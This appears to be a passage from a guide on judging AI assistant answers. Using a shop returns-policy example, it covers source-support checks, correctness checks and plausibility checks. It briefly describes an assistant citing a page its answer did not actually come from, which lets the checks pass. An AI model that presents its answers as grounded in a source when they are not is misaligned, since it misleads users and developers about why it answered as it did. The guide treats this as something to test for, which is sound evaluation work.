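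A citation to the returns page is good enough for a customer who wants to confirm the 30-day limit, even if the assistant didn't get its answer from that page. The source of the answer matters more to the developer. If the assistant says "30 days" because most shops allow 30, and then cites the returns page, every check will pass until the shop changes the page to 14 days. The developer can test for this by editing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

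### When to ask about correctness or plausibility instead

If a program can check an answer directly, it is better to judge whether the answer is correct than whether a source supports it. A calculation or a piece of code needs no supporting passage if the program can recompute the number or run thorough tests. The same goes for a quiz with a reliable answer key, unless the aim is to find out whether the system can show its evidence.

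Some tasks have no source to check against. If a shop asks for ten slogans or a guess about why returns rose in January, a judge of support would reject most of the useful replies. For the guess, the judge could instead assess whether the explanation is plausible and worth investigating, and the shop could label it as a guess.

An implausible answer can also be a sign of an error in the source. If a misprint on the returns page gives customers "10 years", a judge of support should accept the answer "You have 10 years". A second judge, asked only whether the period seems reasonable for a shop, could flag it. The shop should then hold the answer and have someone check the page. Changing the answer to a more believable 30 days would leave the misprint in place, and the page would not support the new answer.
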